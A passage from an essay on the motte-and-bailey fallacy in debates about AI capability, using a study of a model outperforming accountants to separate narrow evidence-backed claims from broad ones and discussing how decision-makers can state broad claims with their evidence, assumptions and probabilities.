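| Opus 5 beat these 12 accountants on four tasks | The study's results |
| It beats accountants at well-defined month-end tasks | A larger sample of such tasks that nobody chose for their effect on models |
| It beats them at accounting | Tests of unclear requests, missing files and difficult clients |
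| Firms will need fewer accountants | The hours each kind of work takes, the cost of checking, and what firms do with the time they save |

The last claim could be true even if the third is false, since a firm might cut staff after automating only the month-end work. Supporting the last claim requires evidence about firms, which no test of the model can provide.

### When different people make the two claims

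The charge of motte-and-bailey can be unfair when the broad and narrow claims come from different people. If one enthusiast writes that AI outperforms accountants, and another says only that Opus 5 did well on four tasks, neither has switched claims. A critic who treats "the AI people" as a single speaker can accuse them of almost any inconsistency.

Shackel answers this objection in the Oxford Uehiro Centre post. Different people can't jointly commit a fallacy, because a fallacy is a single argument, but they can adhere to the same doctrine. Some may then advance the bailey while others protect them by defending the motte. This answer works for a school of thought whose members declare themselves, but less well in debates about AI, where "sceptic" and "enthusiast" are loose labels for people who often disagree with their own side.

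The charge is fair against someone who defends a broad claim by pointing to another person's caveats. Suppose a software salesman circulates Mercor's title, points to Barton's caveats when an accountant complains, and then sends the title to the next customer. The salesman has made both claims, even though he wrote neither. Barton would be responsible for the title but not for how the salesman used it. It is also fair to hold an organisation responsible for both claims if it publishes a broad headline over a careful article, even when different employees wrote them.

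When two people really disagree, it helps to ask each whether they hold the narrow claim or the broad one. The person who holds the narrow claim may turn out to be a critic of the broad one.

### When a decision can't wait

Another objection is that decision-makers need broad claims. A regulator can't write a separate rule for each set of transcripts, and the owner of the firm has to decide this year whether to renew the secretary's contract. If they insist on narrow claims, they may never decide anything. Waiting is also a decision, and it often relies on the untested broad claim that the model isn't good enough yet.

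Broad claims can still pass these checks. The owner can say "I think it would handle most of our meetings, because it did well on 200 of them and ours are similar". That sentence includes the evidence and the assumption that connects it to the firm, both of which a headline leaves out. The secretary can then reply that a third of the firm's meetings are on bad phone lines.

Attaching a probability and a date to a broad claim also helps, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did. Their forecasts of 8% and 16% were broad claims about what AI would be able to do, but each man said how unsure he was, and the forecasts could be tested against the contest's results. A claim like "AI will soon be as good as a mathematician" would have been too vague to test.

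How much support a broad claim needs depends on what happens if it is false. The owner could let the model take the minutes of project meetings for three months, while the secretary checks them and still takes the minutes at disciplinary hearings herself. If the model is worse than he thought, he has lost a few hours of her time. If he dismisses her on the same evidence and is wrong, he may not be able to rehire her.
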